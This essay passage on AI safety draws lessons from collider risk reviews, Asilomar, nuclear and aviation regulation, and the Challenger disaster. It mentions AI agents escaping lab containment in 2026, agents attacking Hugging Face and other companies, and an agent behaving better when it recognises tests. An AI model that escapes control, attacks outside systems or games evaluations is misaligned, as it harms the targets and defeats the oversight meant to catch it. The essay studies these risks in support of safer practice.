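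Kent's most useful proposal for AI is that society should agree on an acceptable risk well before an experiment, and that experts with no stake in the experiment should join the debate. At Brookhaven, physicists who wanted the results to be safe in effect decided what counted as safe. AI companies have the same problem, with far more money involved. They also lack evidence like the physicists' best, which was that the Moon had survived billions of years of similar collisions from cosmic rays. There is no natural record of AI systems more capable than people.

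### When the safety argument may be wrong

CERN later built a more powerful machine, the Large Hadron Collider. Physicists never published odds for a black-hole disaster there, but *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that one physicist, speaking at Oxford, put the odds below 1 in 10^40. No one could be that sure that their reasoning contained no mistake.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why this matters. A safety report gives the probability of disaster if its argument is sound. Call the disaster X and a sound argument A. The probability we care about is

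P(X) = P(X if A) × P(A) + P(X if not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion. There is a one-in-a-thousand chance that its argument contains a serious flaw, and if it does, the chance of disaster is also one in a thousand. The second part of the formula is then

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

The total is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Almost all the remaining risk comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong, so a more precise calculation would hardly reduce the total. The report's own reasoning cannot justify an estimate lower than the risk from that possibility.

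Ord and colleagues give good reasons to think that one in a thousand is not too pessimistic. They cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers if they examined every paper as closely as the top journals do. The CERN team's argument about strangelets had around 30 steps. If each step had only a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of an error somewhere in the argument would be about 0.3%. The argument did have a gap, because it overlooked the fact that only survivors can look back on a clean record. RHIC had been running for five years when two researchers pointed this out and repaired the argument.

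Los Alamos had correctly calculated that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere, but it later badly underestimated the power of one of its own bombs. In 1954 its physicists expected a test called Castle Bravo to release the energy of four to eight million tons of TNT. The test released 15 million because they had overlooked a reaction involving one form of lithium. Fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat and killed one of the crew.

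One objection is that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that not dropping it seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel out. A harder problem is that a reviewer using the formula needs to know how likely a disaster would be if the argument failed, and we rarely know that.

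A second, independent argument greatly reduces the risk. If it also has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw, both arguments will be wrong only one time in a million. With the other numbers unchanged, the total risk falls to about one in 500 million. But if the second argument has a one-in-ten chance of being wrong whenever the first is, perhaps because both teams learned the same theory, the total risk is about one in ten million, fifty times higher. Adding reviewers who think differently from the builders therefore reduces the risk much more than adding reviewers who think like them.

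In AI, the formula has little effect on a researcher who already puts the risk at 10%, since a small chance of error barely changes such a large number. It matters when a company says a model is safe. Suppose tests suggest a one-in-a-million chance that an agent will break out, but there is a one-in-20 chance that it recognised the tests and behaved better than usual. If it did recognise them, the chance of a breakout is one in 100. The overall chance of a breakout is then about one in 2,000, and running the same tests again would not reduce it.

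Scientists may also need to change their habits when trying to rule out a global catastrophe. *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* observes that researchers normally ignore an idea with a 1% chance of being right, because science would otherwise move too slowly. But when the risk is a global catastrophe, even a one-in-a-million chance of error is alarming. The paper recommends assigning one team to argue that the experiment is safe and another to look for flaws.

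### Biologists pause

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut genes from one organism and insert them into another, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some worried that they might create bacteria that caused cancer or resisted antibiotics. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off the most worrying experiments. They had almost no direct evidence of harm and no power to enforce the request, but researchers generally complied.

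About 140 people, most of them biologists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar in California. They agreed that most research on recombinant DNA could resume if the precautions matched the danger. Riskier experiments would need better-sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside them. They judged some experiments too dangerous to do at all. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, turned this approach into detailed rules for the work it paid for. It later relaxed them as experience suggested the risks were lower than feared.

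Asilomar shows that ambitious scientists can stop work before an accident. It arguably worked, although we can't tell how much harm the precautions prevented. Critics complained that the people who wanted to do the experiments had written the rules, and that the organisers had left out biological weapons and wider ethical questions. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed its own temporary halt on some of this research at Harvard and MIT.

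In October 2014 the American government used its money more directly, pausing new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or contagious. Researchers had made a deadly strain of bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, and a series of accidents at federal laboratories had raised doubts about containment. The government could only ask privately funded laboratories to join the pause. It lifted the pause in December 2017 and replaced it with a special review of each proposal. President Trump ordered a new pause in May 2025.

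In December 2024, 38 scientists asked researchers not to create mirror-image bacteria, and funders not to pay for the work, unless strong evidence showed that it would be safe. Some of them had hoped to build mirror-image cells themselves. Many of the molecules of life, such as proteins and DNA, exist in only one of two mirror-image forms. A bacterium built from the opposite forms might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants, and the viruses that normally kill bacteria. No such organism existed, so the scientists inferred the danger from what biologists know about immunity. They thought that nobody could make one for at least a decade.

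The biologists had an advantage that AI researchers lack. A few public funders paid for much of their work, so a change in the funders' rules could stop an experiment at hundreds of universities. Investors fund frontier AI, and they mostly hope to profit from it. The closest equivalent to a research grant is access to chips, which only governments and a few companies control.

Stopping was also easier for the biologists than it would be for AI researchers. No company worth hundreds of billions of dollars depended on mirror-image bacteria, and a biologist who gave up one experiment could do another. AI researchers who want to follow the biologists' example would find it easiest to give up methods that no product depends on yet.

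### Layers, regulators and accident reports

Nuclear engineers assume that parts will break, so they build in several layers of protection. Metal tubes hold the fuel, a steel vessel surrounds the tubes, and a thick building encloses the vessel. Emergency pumps can cool the reactor if the main ones stop. If each of three layers fails in one out of every 100 emergencies, and the failures are independent, all three will fail together in one out of every million emergencies.

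Layers of safeguards offer less protection when a single event can disable all of them. At Fukushima in 2011, a tsunami flooded most of the backup generators and electrical equipment together, and three reactors melted down. If a system has three layers and there is a one-in-1,000 chance that a single event disables them all, the chance of total failure is at least one in 1,000, however reliable each layer is otherwise. AI companies may have this problem when one model monitors another, especially if both come from the same training process and share the same blind spots.

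Government inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission work full time at every American nuclear power plant, and the commission can shut down a reactor. It shut down Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania in 1987 after learning that control-room operators were sleeping on duty. None of the outside evaluators now working with AI companies has such power.

The nuclear industry was slower to learn to share its mistakes. In September 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators misread what was happening and cut off emergency cooling. The plant was running at low power and suffered little damage. But the lesson never reached the operators at Three Mile Island, who made the same mistake in March 1979 and partly melted their reactor. American nuclear companies then founded an institute to inspect one another's plants and circulate reports of problems. Joseph Rees called his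 1994 book about this system *Hostages of Each Other*, because one company's accident could ruin them all. AI companies have a similar reason to help their rivals avoid a disaster.

Aviation also had trouble sharing warnings. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a hill, killing all 92 people on board. A United crew had nearly made the same mistake six weeks earlier but had reported it only to their own company. In 1976 NASA started a confidential reporting system for the whole industry. Pilots, controllers and mechanics can describe a mistake without giving their names to the regulator, which generally waives the penalty for accidental violations. The National Transportation Safety Board, which is separate from the regulator, publishes the causes of crashes.

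Even this system depends on who does the checking. The regulator let Boeing's own staff do much of the work of approving the 737 MAX. Two of the airliners then crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The model was still in service when the second crash happened, less than five months after the first.

Aviation had many survivable accidents to learn from, whereas a global AI catastrophe might leave no one to investigate it. Engineers can usually work out why an aircraft crashed from its wreckage and flight recorders, but investigators of even a small AI accident may have a complete record of what the model did and still not know why.

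### Organisations that rarely fail

In the 1980s a group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, studied organisations that do dangerous work constantly but have remarkably few serious accidents. They called these high-reliability organisations. The group spent time with air traffic controllers, a power company and the crews of aircraft carriers.

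Researchers found that rank mattered less on an aircraft carrier when the work became dangerous. Whoever knew most about the problem made the decisions, and even a junior sailor could halt a landing. In one well-known story from this research, a sailor reported that he had lost a tool on the deck, where a jet engine might suck it in. The officers sent aircraft already in the air to bases on land until the crew found the tool. The next day, the officers praised the sailor at a ceremony.

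That is almost the opposite of a laboratory that celebrates launches and treats caution as slowness. A company could easily copy the ceremony, but it would be harder to copy the system behind it, in which the captain accepts an expensive interruption for what may turn out to be nothing.

The comparison may hold only in part. Carrier crews repeat the same task thousands of times with aircraft they understand, whereas AI laboratories change their technology every few months. Laboratories can also lose customers when they delay a release, a pressure navies don't face. The Berkeley group chose organisations that had already succeeded, so it is hard to know whether their habits caused the success or whether less fortunate organisations had the same habits.

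In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some technologies are so complex, and their parts affect one another so quickly, that serious accidents are inevitable whatever the staff do. Adding safeguards can make such a system harder to understand. If frontier AI is one of these technologies, a better safety culture would make disasters rarer but would not eliminate them, and people would still have to decide whether to build it.

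### How NASA got used to a warning

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed to contain hot gas in one of its booster rockets. Engineers had known about damage to the seals since 1981. The night before the launch, Roger Boisjoly and other engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, warned that cold would stiffen the rubber. They recommended against launching below 12°C, and the forecast was far colder.

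The night before the space shuttle Challenger launched in 1986, engineers at Thiokol, which made its booster rockets, recommended against launching because cold weather could cause the boosters' seals to fail. NASA managers challenged the recommendation. The engineers could not prove that the seals would fail, so Thiokol's managers overruled them, and the shuttle launched at about 2°C.

Diane Vaughan, a sociologist who spent years studying the records, found in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that managers and engineers had mostly followed NASA's rules. She rejected the conclusion, which many people had drawn, that managers knowingly risked seven lives to keep to a schedule. The design was not supposed to allow any damage to the seals. When some appeared, engineers studied it, decided that there was still a margin of safety, and approved the next flight. That flight returned safely,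 so the damage began to seem normal. When worse damage appeared, engineers compared it with what they had already accepted rather than with the original design. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance.

This did not require anyone to be reckless, because each decision looked reasonable compared with the last, even though together they moved the limit a long way. By the final evening, the burden of proof had also reversed, and engineers had to show the launch was dangerous instead of managers having to show it was safe.

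The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the accident, found that NASA managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about one in 100,000 per flight. Working engineers told him it was closer to one in 100. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about one in 68. The second, Columbia, was lost in 2003 after foam broke off the fuel tank and hit it. Foam had often hit the shuttle on earlier flights, and NASA had become used to that too.

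*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares people who warn about AI to the Challenger engineers and argues that the larger the possible disaster, the lower the bar should be for taking a warning seriously. One objection is that only the engineers had objective evidence. The paper replies that nobody had run large trials of the seals in the cold either. Another objection is that the principle would let anyone stop anything by imagining a big enough disaster. The paper replies that this matters little for AI, because the probabilities of disaster that people claim are far from tiny.

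Both replies are fair, but the Challenger engineers had the advantage of being able to point to a particular part and temperature, and a delay of a day or two would probably have solved the problem. Someone who thinks that superintelligent AI could kill everyone usually can't say which launch to postpone or what to wait for.

Vaughan's account fits AI companies best where they deal with repeated small warnings. Normalisation requires people to notice a problem, explain it and then accept it, so OpenAI's failure to act on the early signs of its agents' escapes doesn't prove normalisation by itself. To find out, an investigator would need the messages in which staff discussed those signs. If staff had written "it does that sometimes", Vaughan's explanation would fit very well.

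Before a test begins, a company can protect itself by writing down which result would stop the work. Changing that limit afterwards should require approval from someone outside the project. This would make staff notice when they had moved the limit, though it would not tell them where to set it.

### What AI laboratories can still borrow

AI companies could learn from several of the older professions' habits, even though they have no theory of the disaster they fear, no public funder that can stop the whole field, and no long record of survivable catastrophes. These habits don't depend on any of those things, and some are most useful when people understand a danger poorly.

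An independent reviewer doesn't need a complete theory of AI to find that a supposedly sealed computer has an internet connection, which is the kind of fault that let AI agents out in 2026. To make reviewers more independent than the panels that assessed collider safety, a regulator could choose them, and their fees could come from a common fund that AI companies pay into. It would still be hard to find experts who understand frontier models and have never worked for the companies. The collider panels had a similar problem, because most people who understood colliders were physicists who wanted to use them. It would help to have one team argue that a system is safe and another argue that it isn't, since the reviewers' preferences would at least differ.

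A company can also let staff stop work before anyone agrees on how dangerous it is. Suppose halting a test costs $1 million and an escape would cost $500 million. Halting is worthwhile if more than one alarm in 500 is real, so the company should expect nearly all of its stops to look unnecessary afterwards. It would have to warn staff of this in advance and protect the people who raise false alarms, as the carrier's officers protected the sailor who had lost his own tool.

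Sharing incident reports might bring the quickest benefit. Google's agents broke into three companies two months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. If Google knew by early summer, a confidential report to its competitors could have led OpenAI to check its own tests in time. NASA's system could be a model. A neutral organisation removes names from the reports, keeps them away from anyone who might punish the sender, and warns everyone else about the fault. An AI version would also have to remove details that criminals could use to attack the same systems.

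AI companies may object that reporting incidents would reveal secrets or expose them to lawsuits. Airlines, which also compete fiercely, had the same worries. Governments could address the legal worry by promising that a prompt report would not count against a company in court, while keeping the power to punish companies that hide incidents.
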